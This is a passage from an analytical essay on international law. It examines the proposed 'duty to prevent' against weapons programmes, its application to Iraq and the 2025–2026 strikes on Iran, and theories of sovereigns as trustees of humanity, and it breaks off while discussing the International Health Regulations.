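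Evans also thought the bar for coercion was too low. He cited a passage in which Saddam Hussein seems to warrant intervention "simply because of his absolute power", his past behaviour and his stated intentions. This is slightly unfair, because the passage describes an argument that existing law did not allow Washington to make, although Feinstein and Slaughter clearly regretted the restriction. They also adopted several of the Commission's limits on force, including last resort, proportional means and reasonable prospects, but left out any equivalent of the just-cause threshold. They did not specify how close a regime must be to a weapon, or how likely to use it, before others may attack. Evans complained that "all bets seem to be off" once the peaceful measures had run their course, and the article contains no answer to that objection.

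Feinstein and Slaughter's argument is weakest on proof. They conceded that clear evidence of an imminent threat is rare, and mentioned the 1998 American strike on a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, where evidence of chemical weapons work was still thin years later. They proposed acting earlier, when there would usually be even less evidence. Evans accepted that a state need not always wait until an attack is imminent, but insisted that the threat must be real. He suggested a sliding scale, on which a more distant threat or thinner evidence requires wider international support.

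Evans's objection that Feinstein and Slaughter were too ready to bypass the Security Council was weaker. He wanted regional organisations to act only with the Council's support, even if that came afterwards, and he doubted that an open-ended mandate for NATO would appeal to most other countries. But his own Commission had considered fallbacks in case the Council failed to act, and Feinstein and Slaughter gave the same reason for theirs. The best defence of Evans's position is that people are already dying in a massacre, whereas a weapons programme that is years from completion usually leaves time to go back to the Council.

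Evans's final objection was that the new duty could destroy the doctrine it claimed to extend. The Commission had addressed a real gap, since the UN Charter provides no firm basis for stopping a massacre inside a state. But the Charter already has rules for threats between states, in Article 51 and Chapter VII, and the duty to prevent would merely stretch them. Evans feared that if governments came to see the two proposals as a pair, the responsibility to protect would be "strangled at birth". Governments endorsed the responsibility to protect the following year, but they left out Feinstein and Slaughter's duty to prevent, so his prediction was never tested.

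Evans instead wanted tougher rules that would treat all countries, including Norway and North Korea, the same in law. To limit supply, he listed tighter regulation of nuclear fuel production, stricter export controls, an end to painless withdrawal from the NPT, and a treaty to stop the production of material for bombs. He thought that most states seek such weapons for security, prestige or domestic political reasons, and that nuclear-armed states could reduce the temptation by ending the development of new classes of weapon, getting serious about arms reductions, and no longer accepting some countries' weapons while condemning others'.

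This scheme is fairer, and more governments could accept it, but it does not fully answer the complaint that prompted the 2004 article. The NPT was already written in general terms, and Iran, Iraq and North Korea had still built advanced programmes, partly within its rules. Evans called for proper resources for enforcement, but resources help only if governments agree on what to do when a state breaks the rules and refuses to stop.

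### Iraq

Feinstein and Slaughter used Iraq to show what the duty they proposed would have changed. They imagined that in March 2003 the United States and Britain had accepted a French, German and Russian proposal to flood Iraq with inspectors instead of invading. The inspectors would presumably have found what American forces later seemed to be finding: an intention and a capacity to build weapons of mass destruction, but no existing stocks. Feinstein and Slaughter did not think it would then have been right to send the inspectors home and leave Saddam's regime intact. In their view, the Security Council should have recognised from the start that the danger came from the regime and its ambitions together. It could have declared Iraq a subject of special concern and sought to prosecute Saddam for his crimes of the 1980s while the inspections went on.

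That would have been far better than the invasion, but it also shows how hard it would be for a suspected state to clear itself. Iraq had no weapons stocks, which was the main thing its accusers had asked it to prove, yet on this account it would have remained under suspicion because of its ruler's character and aims. Inspectors cannot certify that a dictator has given up an ambition, so the only sure way to satisfy the test would have been a change of regime. A ruler who sees this has little reason to cooperate with inspectors.

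Patrick Flood, a retired American diplomat, drew a stricter lesson in *A Next Rwanda?* (2005). He blamed "extremely faulty" intelligence for Washington's conclusions about Iraqi weapons and links to al-Qaeda, and noted that inspections were producing valuable information when the decision to invade was made. He wanted a high standard of proof for any preemptive action, with several reliable sources pointing unambiguously to the same conclusion. He would let regional bodies authorise force to stop mass killing, but only the Security Council could authorise it against a state's nuclear programme. This is close to Evans's sliding scale, in that it places the strictest control on the decision where the evidence is hardest to interpret.

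The Iraq war also made humanitarian intervention less popular, even though the official case for invading had been about weapons. In Ivo Daalder's *Beyond Preemption* (2007), Susan Rice and Andrew Loomis wrote that exhaustion with Iraq had led some foreign policy experts to call for a return to traditional realism, which gives less weight to how other governments treat their people.

### Iran

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear and missile sites on 13 June 2025, and nine days later the United States bombed nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. On 28 February 2026, Israel and the United States started a wider war, in which Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was killed. Iran was one of the cases Feinstein and Slaughter had in mind in 2004, when they described it as a country that sponsored terrorism, repressed democracy and had clear nuclear ambitions. However, neither Israel nor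 the United States appealed to the duty that Feinstein and Slaughter had proposed.

Both claimed self-defence. In *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, Danon and Sa'ar (2025) told the Security Council that Iran had accelerated secret work on a bomb and that this was the "last window of opportunity" to stop it. They also cited a finding by the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, that Iran was in breach of its inspection obligations. ThePrint reports that Iran has long denied seeking nuclear weapons.

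The American letter about the June strikes, which the UN circulated as *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i.* (2025), relied on the collective self-defence of Israel. It then made an argument close to that of the 2004 article. Because of the Iranian regime's record of "internal and external atrocities", Washington saw "no basis to believe" that Iran's nuclear intentions were peaceful. The letter thus treated a government's cruelty at home as evidence about its nuclear programme, and Iran had to overcome a presumption that it was lying.

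The United States reasoned similarly in 2026. In its *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), it again invoked Article 51 and wanted the threat judged in light of decades of "malign foreign and domestic conduct". Six weeks later, the State Department's legal adviser set out the fullest version of the case in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He argued that the United States was not relying on an imminent attack because it was already in an armed conflict with Iran that had never ended. In a footnote, he added that the last effective chance to defend people against a nuclear attack by a "rogue regime" would come before it obtained the weapon and the ability to use it. Feinstein and Slaughter had also argued for acting before a regime gets the weapon, but they meant the decision to be collective, whereas the footnote treats it as part of each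 state's own right of self-defence.

Many lawyers rejected these arguments. In *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, Finucane (2026), a former State Department lawyer, concluded that the March letter failed to identify a legal basis for the attack. A commentary at Just Security, a law and policy website, called the later memo "legally unpersuasive and analytically confused". In *When Is an Illegal War Morally Defensible?*, Evans (2026) found no threat imminent or large enough to justify attacking without the Council's approval.

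None of the American documents mentions the responsibility to protect, and neither does Israel's letter of June 2025. In its letter of March 2026, quoted at length in Meletis's *The attack on Iran at the UN* (2026), Israel accuses Tehran of "mass atrocities" against its own citizens. But it claims self-defence and presents the possible liberation of Iranians as a further benefit of weakening the regime. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, used language close to the doctrine's when he told the Council that a sovereign government's most fundamental duty is to protect its people (Daily Alert, *Peace Is Not Preserved by Appeasing Those Who Threaten It*, 2026). He evidently meant Americans, whom he thought the strikes would protect.

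Commentators made the connection to the doctrine. In January 2026, during mass protests in Iran, President Trump had promised that the United States would come to the rescue of peaceful protesters if the Iranian government killed them. The government then killed thousands. *How humanitarian concern became perverted into a justification for war* (New Savanna, 2026) quotes Amanda Taub of the *New York Times*, who reported that experts believed the attempt to create a humanitarian exception had left a weakness in the rules on the use of force that leaders could now exploit. One of those experts, Kate Cronin-Furman, used the term "zombie norms" for norms that no longer constrain anyone but can still make a war sound respectable.

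The philosopher Peter Singer and Savita Pawnday, who directs the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, replied in *The responsibility to protect and war against Iran* that the doctrine created no such loophole, since the 2005 text requires the Security Council to authorize force. They also said the Trump administration had not tried to justify the strikes as human rights protection or atrocity prevention. That is true of the legal case, but American politicians did use humanitarian rhetoric in public, as Pattison observes in *The Ethics of Intervention in Iran*. He considers the humanitarian grounds even weaker than those for the Iraq war. In *Washington Invoked Iran's Human Rights Abuses to Justify War* (2026), Jared Bell complains that the United States then neglected to raise human rights in its negotiations with Iran.

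The original doctrine fitted the killings in January much better than the duty to prevent fitted the bombing. Singer and Pawnday cite Amnesty International estimates ranging from 5,000 to 20,000 or more deaths, and Evans compares the intensity of the killing to the atrocities in Rwanda and the Balkans. He still thinks the war failed the moral test, because the attackers had other motives and no plausible plan for leaving Iranians better off.

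The attacks would have failed Feinstein and Slaughter's conditions too. Neither the Security Council nor any regional organisation had authorised them. The United States claimed to have exhausted peaceful measures, but the war began after a third round of talks, and more were being prepared, according to the UN summary in Iran Watch's *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East* (2026). It is also unclear how much the bombing prevented. Less than nine months after the strikes of June 2025, the United States told the Council that Iran was trying to rebuild its nuclear programme.

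### The argument for disarmament

Other writers have used the doctrine against states that already have nuclear weapons. Benedict (2013), in *Does the “responsibility to protect” include nuclear disarmament?*, drew her evidence from a conference in Oslo that March, where experts told representatives of 127 states what a nuclear explosion would do. The effects would cross borders and governments could not cope with them, and the UN and the Red Cross had concluded that they could not either. Benedict reasoned that if nobody can protect people after a detonation, the only way to exercise the responsibility is to prevent one, and the only sure way to do that is to eliminate the weapons. She cited as a precedent the international inspectors who had just begun destroying Syria's chemical weapons.

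Benedict's argument has an advantage over the 2004 proposal because it does not depend on the character of any government. Neither a democracy nor a dictatorship can protect a city from a nuclear explosion. The argument also covers accidents, which the Commission's references to a state's inability to act could include. But the 2005 text is limited to four crimes, and an accidental detonation is not one of them. Nuclear-armed states would also reply that their weapons protect their people by deterring attack, so disarming would breach the inward duty. Whether deterrence makes people safer is a factual dispute that the doctrine cannot settle. The Syrian precedent is also weaker than it looks, since the inspectors had the Syrian government's cooperation, and no outside body could compel the United States or Russia to disarm.

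### Selectivity, proof and the exemption of the strong

For other technologies, the test of internal checks would often select the wrong states. It depends on outsiders and domestic critics being able to see what an open society is doing. They often can when the work is a large government weapons programme, but much less so when a private company protects it as a trade secret. With frontier AI, the test would also miss both leading countries, the United States because it has internal checks and China because it is too powerful.

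Proof would usually be harder as well. Inspectors can weigh uranium and count missiles, yet the intelligence on Iraq was still badly wrong. If the same equipment has both harmless and dangerous uses, many states will have the capacity, and the accusation will depend on their intentions, which accusers tend to infer from how much they distrust the government. Requiring a suspected state to prove its innocence may be reasonable when outsiders demand only an inspection, because an innocent state loses little by allowing one. It is much harder to defend when the penalty for failing is an air strike. At the Security Council on the first day of the 2026 war, Russia's delegate brought up the false claims about Iraqi weapons, and any government that makes a similar accusation about another technology should expect to be reminded of them too.

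The exemption for strong states also gives weaker ones a reason to become strong quickly. Evans thought the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026 because it was relatively weak, and at the same Council meeting the Arab League's observer pointed out that Israel refuses to join the NPT. A government that expects to be judged by its character, and spared only if it is powerful, may well develop the dangerous technology sooner and more secretly. Feinstein and Slaughter could reply that stopping some dangerous programmes is better than stopping none. That argument is good when the danger comes mainly from small states, as they believed it did with nuclear proliferation, but poor when the great powers lead the technology's development.

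## Does being sovereign create duties to people in other countries?

Feinstein and Slaughter's duty to prevent depended on a responsibility that states owe to foreigners, but neither they nor the 2001 Commission explained where that responsibility would come from. Three theories try to justify it. All are versions of trustee sovereignty, the view that a state holds its authority partly in trust for all humanity and must weigh the interests of people outside its borders. Eyal Benvenisti, an Israeli international lawyer, describes states as trustees of humanity. The law professors Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent describe them as fiduciaries, who must use their power over another person's affairs for that person's benefit, as a guardian does for a child. David Luban draws on both accounts for his responsibility to humanity, or R2H. The American diplomat Richard Haass reaches a similar conclusion,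 which he calls sovereign obligation, from the practical needs of states.

Suppose a government plans to study dangerous animal viruses in a laboratory three kilometres from its border, upwind of a foreign town. The work may lead to vaccines that both countries could use. The townspeople have no vote in the country that will license the laboratory. They ask its government to send trucks carrying infectious waste by a different road, which is just as short and cheap but avoids the river they drink from. They also want a second set of air filters, which would be expensive, and ideally they would like the laboratory to be built somewhere else.

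### Benvenisti's trustees of humanity

Benvenisti (2013), in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, compares the older idea of sovereignty to owning a large estate separated from other properties by rivers or deserts. He thinks a state today is more like the owner of a small apartment in a crowded high-rise with two hundred families, none of whom can move out. Governments' routine decisions shape the lives of people far away who have no say in them. Benvenisti wants the law to recognise how much states affect outsiders. He would not replace states with global institutions, because states still make much policy and also review what global bodies decide.

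In *AJIL Symposium* (Benvenisti 2013), an online discussion of the article, he summarises three grounds for the duty:

- **Self-determination:** if each people governs itself without regard to others, everyone loses control over whatever foreigners decide for them. The value behind self-government is therefore also a reason to listen to outsiders.
- **Equal moral worth:** if all individuals count equally, a government that treats foreigners worse than citizens has to justify the difference.
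- **The shared earth:** if the earth belongs to everyone, a state that keeps part of it for its own use owes the others an explanation.

Benvenisti (2015), in *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, finds the idea of a shared earth as far back as Cicero. The seventeenth-century lawyer Hugo Grotius borrowed Cicero's comparison of a sovereign's right to its territory with a theatregoer's right to a seat, which lasts as long as the show.

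Benvenisti keeps the duties modest because he does not want to load states with global burdens before there is a fair way to share them. A state must take foreigners' interests into account when it makes and carries out policy, and must give those it affects a voice in its decisions. It must accommodate their interests if it loses nothing by doing so, and in catastrophes it may have to accept some loss. It must also justify treating foreigners differently and be accountable to them to some degree. The duties apply to legislatures, executives and courts, and hold even if other states do not reciprocate, although a government may consider the lack of reciprocity when it decides. It may also give priority to its own citizens.

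In the example, the government would have to hear the townspeople before it licensed the laboratory, and explain why it accepted or refused each request. It would have to reroute the trucks. It could refuse to move the laboratory if it had weighed the request honestly and had good reasons. The filters are a harder case because they cost money. Luban says Benvenisti's proposal covers only benefits that cost a state's own people nothing, which would let the government refuse to buy them, but Benvenisti's summary makes an exception for catastrophes. If the exception covers preventing an epidemic, the government may have to buy the filters. If it covers only relief after a disaster, the government would not have to spend money on the townspeople until they had fallen ill.

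Even a public hearing takes up officials' time, so a government that wanted to avoid accommodating outsiders could always point to a cost. The rule must therefore mean something like "no significant cost", and the government that owes the duty will usually judge what is significant.

It is also unclear who should have a voice. Benvenisti cites two answers from political theory. Robert Goodin would include everyone who might be affected by any possible result of a decision, which for a virus laboratory could mean everyone in the world. Nancy Fraser would include those subject to the governance structure that sets the ground rules for their interaction. That might leave out the town, whose people live under another government's rules. A workable answer would be to hear the townspeople directly and let governments or international bodies speak for people further away, but this gives most of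 the world a much weaker voice than the word "trustee" suggests.

Christopher McCrudden, a human rights lawyer at Queen's University Belfast, doubts that the three grounds can support even these duties. McCrudden (2013), in *AJIL Symposium*, complains that Benvenisti relies on the authority of philosophers to claim that individuals have equal worth but never explains what makes them equal, so it is hard to tell what follows from the claim. Writers who start from human dignity more often conclude that a state must not violate foreigners' human rights, whereas Benvenisti extends the state's duties to every decision that may harm anyone abroad. McCrudden also finds no historical evidence that humanity ever authorised states to hold their territories, which the argument from a shared earth seems to him to assume. This last objection is the easiest to answer, because the argument doesn't need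 that history if it concerns only what could justify keeping other people off a piece of land today.

McCrudden's worry about scope is more serious. His example is the British debate over whether to obey the European Court of Human Rights on prisoners' right to vote. British defiance may encourage governments with much worse records to ignore the Court too, so on Benvenisti's theory British politicians would have to consider people in those countries. McCrudden asks whether think-tank writers and retired judges would have the same obligation. A duty this wide is hardly minimal, even if each thing it requires is small. The laboratory is a better case for the theory because it would physically endanger foreigners directly, not through other governments' choices.

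### Criddle and Fox-Decent's fiduciaries of humanity

Benvenisti starts from the effects that states have on one another, whereas Criddle and Fox-Decent start from what makes authority legitimate. One of the two central ideas in their 2016 book, *Fiduciaries of Humanity*, is the prohibition on unilateralism, which means that no party has the authority to dictate terms to another of equal standing. *The Internal Morality of International Law* (Fox-Decent and Criddle 2018) restates both ideas. The prohibition combines Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person as a mere means, which rules out actual abuse, with the republican principle of non-domination, which rules out arbitrary power over others even if its holder never uses it.

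Under the other idea, the fiduciary criterion of legitimacy, an official act is legitimate only if it can be understood as done in the name of, or on behalf of, the people subject to it. A government that requires health warnings on cigarette packets restricts free expression, but it can reasonably claim to act on behalf of everyone the rule affects. A government that tortures people cannot reasonably claim to act on their behalf. On this theory, international law gives states their public powers on condition that they meet the criterion.

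On this view, the clearest duty to outsiders concerns refugees. International law authorises states to hold the earth's surface under joint stewardship. If every state turned away a woman who had fled her own country, she would be trespassing wherever she stood, and nobody could claim that the law had divided up the earth on her behalf. Fox-Decent and Criddle conclude that states must share in protecting refugees, and that none may withdraw from the rule against sending them back to danger. Each state is then a fiduciary both for its own people and for humanity. Gowder (2017), in *Institutions and Instrumentalization in International Law*, reads the duties to humanity as secondary ones, which a state shares with other states and with international institutions. According to Luban, Criddle and Fox-Decent focus mainly on international organisations as humanity's fiduciaries, while Benvenisti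 focuses on states.

The fiduciary criterion suits refugees because a state that turns them away is using its power on them. It suits the town near the laboratory less well, since the host government gives the townspeople no orders and it would be odd to say that the host must license the laboratory in their name. The prohibition on unilateralism is more useful. The host would be imposing a danger on its neighbour's people if it built the laboratory entirely on its own terms, and the neighbour would be dictating to the host if it ordered the host to stop. The two governments should therefore negotiate in good faith and, if they cannot agree, go to an impartial arbitrator or court. This gives the town's government more than Benvenisti does, because the host no longer makes the final decision. The townspeople may get less, since they have to rely on their government to press their case.

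Criddle and Fox-Decent say that international law already requires such cooperation. Their *Mandatory Multilateralism* (2019) lists at least five domains in which states may not simply stay out: rival claims to territory, conflicting legal entitlements, common resources, threats to peace, and grave breaches of human rights and international criminal law. The laboratory would probably come under conflicting entitlements, because the host has a right to use its land and the neighbour has a right to be free of serious harm. In *Mandatory Cooperation Under International Law* (2026), they argue that states must work together on any matter of common concern, including cross-border pollution and rivers, even without a treaty.

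Courts have not always gone that far. Criddle and Fox-Decent examine, among other disputes, Bolivia's case against Chile, which had taken Bolivia's coast in a nineteenth-century war. In 2018 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that Chile had no legal obligation to negotiate over giving Bolivia access to the Pacific. A country's strong interest in a matter does not by itself legally oblige its neighbour to negotiate over it.

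The theory also needs a way to tell when one state is dictating to another. Nearly everything a country does affects its neighbours, and a government could hardly set interest rates if it had to negotiate over every effect. Exposing foreigners to a deadly virus clearly counts as dictating, but attracting nurses from the town's hospital to the laboratory with better wages probably does not, even though it could also lead to deaths.

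The law professors Ethan Leib and Stephen Galoob raise a different objection, about motives. As Luban reports it, they argue that fiduciaries must deliberate in the right way, giving priority to the interests of those they serve, while under international law it matters only whether a state complies. Criddle and Fox-Decent reply that this picture of fiduciaries is inaccurate. Suppose the host's officials ignore everything the townspeople tell them, then install the filters because a newspaper has embarrassed the minister. The town still has its filters, and a legal system that also had to establish what the minister was thinking would be very hard to run. Requiring written reasons is more practical, because outsiders can at least compare them with the evidence.

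### Luban's responsibility to humanity

Luban arrives at a duty to people in other countries by considering how to keep peace. He concludes that states could not do so even if each protected the human rights of its own people, as Deng and Annan wanted, because they face threats that no government can control alone, however good its human rights record. Some of these threats are side effects of progress. Extreme poverty fell from 60 per cent of the world's population in 1970 to less than 10 per cent, and people live much longer. But older people who keep working leave fewer jobs for the young, and youth unemployment is a source of unrest and violence. Disease spreads easily in crowded slums, travellers can turn a local epidemic into a pandemic, and a pandemic can cause panic and military responses. Climate change will drive people into countries that do not want them.

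Luban considers the reply that these are all human rights problems, so the solution is still for states to respect human rights. He doubts that calling a pandemic a human rights violation helps. Even if it did, under the existing doctrine each state is responsible for protecting human rights within its own borders, and the international community steps in if it fails. That arrangement works badly for the laboratory. If a virus escaped, the host state might treat all its own residents promptly, fully meeting its duty to them, while the infection spread through the town across the border.

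R2H keeps the existing condition that a state must protect rights at home, and adds that it must cooperate with other states to control cross-border threats to peace. Luban takes this to include caring for outsiders' interests, beyond not harming them unjustifiably. A state could therefore breach R2H by refusing to join an effort that needs its help, even if it injures no one. The threat doesn't have to start on that state's territory. If a rich country's commercial practices provoke violence in a poorer country with valuable resources, Luban thinks the rich country can rightly regard the danger as partly of its own making.

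R2H would require the laboratory's host country to take part in whatever the affected countries need to do together, such as sharing test results, monitoring disease on both sides of the border and planning for an escape. The countries would also discuss the expensive filters, and the neighbour might reasonably have to pay for some of them. R2H would not settle where the laboratory should be. The neighbour would also have duties under R2H, and could not refuse to share its own disease data and then complain that it had received no warning.

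Luban develops R2H by broadening the responsibility to protect, which he finds too narrow in three ways: it covers only the core atrocity crimes, deals mainly with conflicts inside states, and draws too much attention to military intervention. R2H would cover all matters of grave international concern, between states as well as within them. Under the responsibility to protect, the international community takes over once a state has failed to protect its people, whereas R2H requires every state, including those that would otherwise be judging the rest, to consider outsiders in the ordinary conduct of its affairs.

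He says that the usual ("modal") response to a breach should be legal and political, not military. He widens the part of the responsibility to protect that covers diplomatic, humanitarian and other peaceful means. But R2H is still a form of conditional sovereignty, so a state that refuses to cooperate ought to lose its protection against pressure short of war, just as a state that abuses its own people does. If the host rejected any joint safety scheme, other states could exclude it from scientific programmes or trade arrangements, but R2H would not justify bombing the laboratory.

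Unlike Benvenisti, Luban addresses cases where helping outsiders requires sacrifices from a state's own people. He argues that they are part of humanity and will suffer from shared threats too, so short-term sacrifices serve their longer-term interests. He adds that a government is responsible to its citizens' descendants, who will face worse dangers the longer it delays. To show how much we already care about these descendants, he borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, in which you learn that an asteroid will destroy all human life thirty days after your death. Scheffler believes this knowledge would take the meaning out of most of what you do, including searching for a cure for cancer.

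This brings Luban close to enlightened self-interest, which McCrudden had suggested as one alternative to Benvenisti's grounds, along with promises and membership of a common community. Self-interest gives the host country a good reason to guard against a virus that would spread back to it within weeks. But if the laboratory handled a toxin that could drift over the town but could not spread from person to person, the host's grandchildren would have little to fear, and self-interest would provide no strong reason to buy the filters. Benvenisti's appeal to equal moral worth is the better argument in that case, although he would ask the host to spend very little. Even when every country is in danger, each would prefer the others to pay, and Luban admits that overcoming this will take great ingenuity.

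Voters may also be hostile to the idea. Luban replies that a democratic majority has no general right to do whatever it likes, since it may not launch an aggressive war or violate human rights. This shows that international law can limit majorities, but not that it should do so here. Wars of aggression are already illegal, whereas the responsibilities in R2H are, as Luban himself says, not yet legal obligations. Refusing to pay for the filters is also not comparable to an invasion, and a politician who refuses may have been elected on a promise to cut spending.

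### What outsiders would get, and who could enforce it

None of the three theories gives the townspeople a veto. Benvenisti gives them a hearing, a reasoned answer, and any changes that leave the host no worse off. He prefers this to more generous schemes because redistributing wealth to poor foreigners, or protecting their rights from abroad, can still treat them "as objects rather than as agents". A hearing is a weak right if the officials have already made up their minds, but it is still worth having. The townspeople may know things the officials don't, such as that the river floods the waste road every spring, and domestic opponents of the project can use a bad official answer against the government.

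Criddle and Fox-Decent's requirement to negotiate could come close to a veto in practice. If the host had to wait for a ruling before building, the neighbour could delay the laboratory for years by obstructing the negotiations. Otherwise, the host could finish the laboratory before the judges ruled. R2H would give the neighbour a say in running a joint scheme, but other members could outvote it.

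Enforcement is a problem for all three. McCrudden reads Benvenisti's duties as unenforceable in international courts or in the courts of the people affected, though they might carry some legal weight in the courts of the state making the decision. The townspeople would then have to sue the host in its own courts. Domestic judges have used trusteeship to control officials before. The Israeli Supreme Court reasoned in 1962 that public agencies must manage their property as trustees of the citizens, and the American "public trust doctrine" helped develop environmental law. But these precedents concern what a government owes its own public.

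Luban expects the law to change gradually, through steps that seem dull at the time. For example, World Trade Organization tribunals have read the ban on discriminating against foreigners as a duty to consider foreigners' interests when making policy. The Aarhus Convention, an environmental treaty among European and Central Asian countries, requires its members to give environmental information to citizens of other member states. If both countries in the example belonged to it, the townspeople could ask for this information about the laboratory without having to persuade anyone that states are trustees.

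The International Court of Justice's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change supports part of the case. The Court held that customary law, which binds states without a treaty, obliges them to prevent significant harm to the environment and to cooperate in protecting it. A state meets the duty to prevent harm by taking the measures reasonably available to it, even if harm still occurs. Those measures can include assessing the risk and notifying and consulting other states. If the laboratory threatened significant environmental damage across the border, the neighbouring government could already demand these measures. They are close to what Benvenisti wants, except that the host would consult a government rather than the people who live downwind.

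International Law Blog's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Future Generations* (2026) quotes the Court using Benvenisti's phrase "trustees of humanity" to describe present generations, rather than states, which must pass on dignified living conditions to later generations. The Court used the principle behind the phrase only as a guide to interpreting other rules. In Völkerrechtsblog's *From Carbon Sovereignty to Trusteeship of the Climate Commons* (2025), Jannika Jahn and Nele Suchantke extend the idea to states, which they think must now justify how they use their territory when it affects the climate. Benvenisti makes a similar claim in an essay whose abstract appears in International Law Reporter's *Benvenisti* (2026). He finds a "striking convergence" between the opinion and his own theory, but grants that the Court developed the idea in ways he had not foreseen. The opinion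 is better evidence for duties of prevention and cooperation than for the theory that sovereignty itself is a trust.

### Does trusteeship repeat colonial rule?

European powers used the language of trusteeship to govern other peoples, supposedly for their own good. The Berlin conference, which formalised the division of African lands in 1885, spoke of improving the "moral and material well-being" of their inhabitants, and the League of Nations later used trusteeship to justify a new form of colonial rule. According to Benvenisti, the historian Andrew Fitzmaurice shows that trusteeship served the imperial powers' economic interests and asks whether this history has ruined the concept. Evan Fox-Decent himself raised the same worry in an article with Ian Dahlman on indigenous peoples. They quote C. S. Lewis's warning that a tyranny exercised sincerely for the good of its victims may be the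 most oppressive kind, because it classes them with infants.

Luban answers that only the connotations of the word are objectionable. A colonial trustee ruled a people who had no state of their own, but the former colonies are now sovereign, and under R2H each of them is both a trustee and a beneficiary. Nobody is anyone else's subject, so he considers the fear of colonialism unfounded. This reply succeeds against the strict comparison, because the host's duty to listen to the town gives the neighbouring country no authority to govern the host. Benvenisti also says explicitly that his theory limits states and does not license them to intervene.

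However, the reply works less well for peoples who never got a state. Making a country a trustee does not also make trustees of the indigenous peoples whose land lies inside it. If the government agreed with all its neighbours to put the laboratory on an indigenous people's land, every state involved might have met its duties to the others. The indigenous people would have to rely on what the government owes its own residents, and colonial governments also claimed to look after the people they ruled.

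Equal duties can also have very unequal effects. McCrudden points out that the United States would have obligations to the citizens of Haiti, and Haiti to those of the United States. This symmetry is reassuring only if Haiti can get an answer from the United States as easily as the United States can get one from Haiti. Armin von Bogdandy and Dana Schmalz, of the Max Planck Institute for international law in Heidelberg, similarly note that some owners in the apartment building have special voting rights in the owners' association, and a mansion out of town to escape to when the neighbours annoy them.

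The idea of a shared earth is a deeper problem than the word "trusteeship", because colonisers relied on it too. The eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel taught that the earth belongs to mankind in general and that sovereigns owe it to mankind to use their land efficiently. He concluded that Europeans, short of space at home, could lawfully settle land for which its inhabitants had "no particular need". Benvenisti relies on the same premise, so he needs a reason why it does not lead to the same result. His minimal duties provide one, because under them a state that uses its land badly owes outsiders an explanation but does not forfeit the land. Any more demanding version of these duties would have to keep that limit.

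Someone also has to decide what humanity's interests are. Luban cites Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party and who warned that whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat. Luban responds that humanity is an unfinished project, "an immature people" that has not yet recognised itself as a people and will do so by building shared responses to shared threats. He does not want a world government. He concedes that he took the metaphor from colonialism. It is a risky metaphor because some states will always think of themselves as mature and offer to speak for the rest.

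Benvenisti's own defence of the word "trustee" seems stronger than Luban's. He thinks we should keep it because its history reminds us that trustees abuse their power, and he finds "stewardship" and "fiduciary" worse because they carry no such warning. He sees a trustee as somebody we have no reason to trust, who must therefore account for his actions and prove that he is serving our interests. He adds that Gandhi, who knew what colonial trusteeship had done, still used the term to argue that the rich hold their wealth on behalf of the poor.

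This defence depends on outsiders being able to make the trustee account for itself. If the laboratory is in a rich country and the town is in a poor one, the townspeople could use Benvenisti's duties to get a hearing they would otherwise struggle to get. But suppose the laboratory is in the poor country, which needs it to study a disease that kills its cattle, and the town is in the rich one. The rich country can use the same duties to demand studies, hearings and explanations until the laboratory runs out of money. The rich country would owe the same duties for its own laboratories, but the poor country could do much less to enforce them.

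## Which duties over cross-border hazards have states accepted in practice?

Trustee sovereignty rests on a moral argument, which a government can reject. Other writers have derived similar duties from what governments might agree to. Some such agreements have existed for decades, so we can check which duties states accepted and what happened when a state failed to carry them out.

### Two policy versions of the outward duty

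Jones, Pascual and Stedman, in *Power and Responsibility*, a 2009 book written with the new Obama administration in mind, call for "responsible sovereignty", the principle that states must protect their own people and cooperate across borders to safeguard common resources and tackle common threats. The principle is close to Luban's responsibility to humanity, but it does not specify what a government must do about a particular virus or reactor. Brookings' *Changing How We Address Global and National Security* therefore lists negotiated understandings of how the principle applies to each issue among the prerequisites. It also distinguishes major powers, which need persuading to act responsibly, from weak states, which need the capacity to do so.

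Haass (2016) distinguishes sovereign obligation from the responsibility to protect, which he takes to cover a government's duties to its own citizens. Sovereign obligation concerns "what a country owes to other countries", and it leaves intact a country's borders and most of its freedom to act at home. Its strictest demands concern private actors. On terrorism and cyberattacks, a government must do everything it can to stop others from carrying out prohibited acts from its territory and punish those who do. A state that tolerated a gang of hackers would clearly breach this duty.

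In *World Order 2.0* (The Strategist, 2017), a shorter version of the essay, Haass writes that progress on these obligations will come "only voluntarily, from countries themselves", after decades of consultation. But Stuster (2017), in *The State of Sovereignty*, reports that the penalties in Haass's book for states that fail to meet their obligations range from naming and shaming to economic sanctions and even military action. Haass is still wary of anything like the duty to prevent, because few governments would support attacks on a weapons programme at an early stage, and frequent attacks would make the world more violent. Meirowitz (2017), in *Book Review*, doubts that anyone could enforce sovereign obligation against countries such as Russia and North Korea.

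Haass thought the idea was already well advanced in global health, where the main problem was weak national capacity. On weapons proliferation, he thought states agreed on the norms but not on how to enforce them. Three existing regimes, which bind states in different ways, provide a test:

| | International Health Regulations | Early Notification Convention | Security Council Resolution 1540 |
|---|---|---|---|
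| Adopted | 2005, amended 2024 | 1986 | 2004 |
| Hazard | Infectious disease and other health emergencies | Nuclear accidents | Weapons of mass destruction reaching non-state groups |
| How a state becomes bound | Automatically, unless it objects by a deadline | By choosing to join | By the Council's decision, with no opt-out |
| States covered | 197 | More than 120 | All UN members, now 193 |
| Who receives reports | World Health Organization (WHO) | Affected states and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | A committee of the Council's members |

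### Infectious disease

China was slow to disclose the outbreak of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, that began there in late 2002. SARS led WHO's members to rewrite the International Health Regulations in 2005. A government must now assess whether any unusual outbreak has serious effects, is unexpected, could spread abroad, or could lead to travel or trade restrictions. If at least two of these are true, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. The 24 hours start only once it has made the assessment, so a reluctant government has some room to delay.

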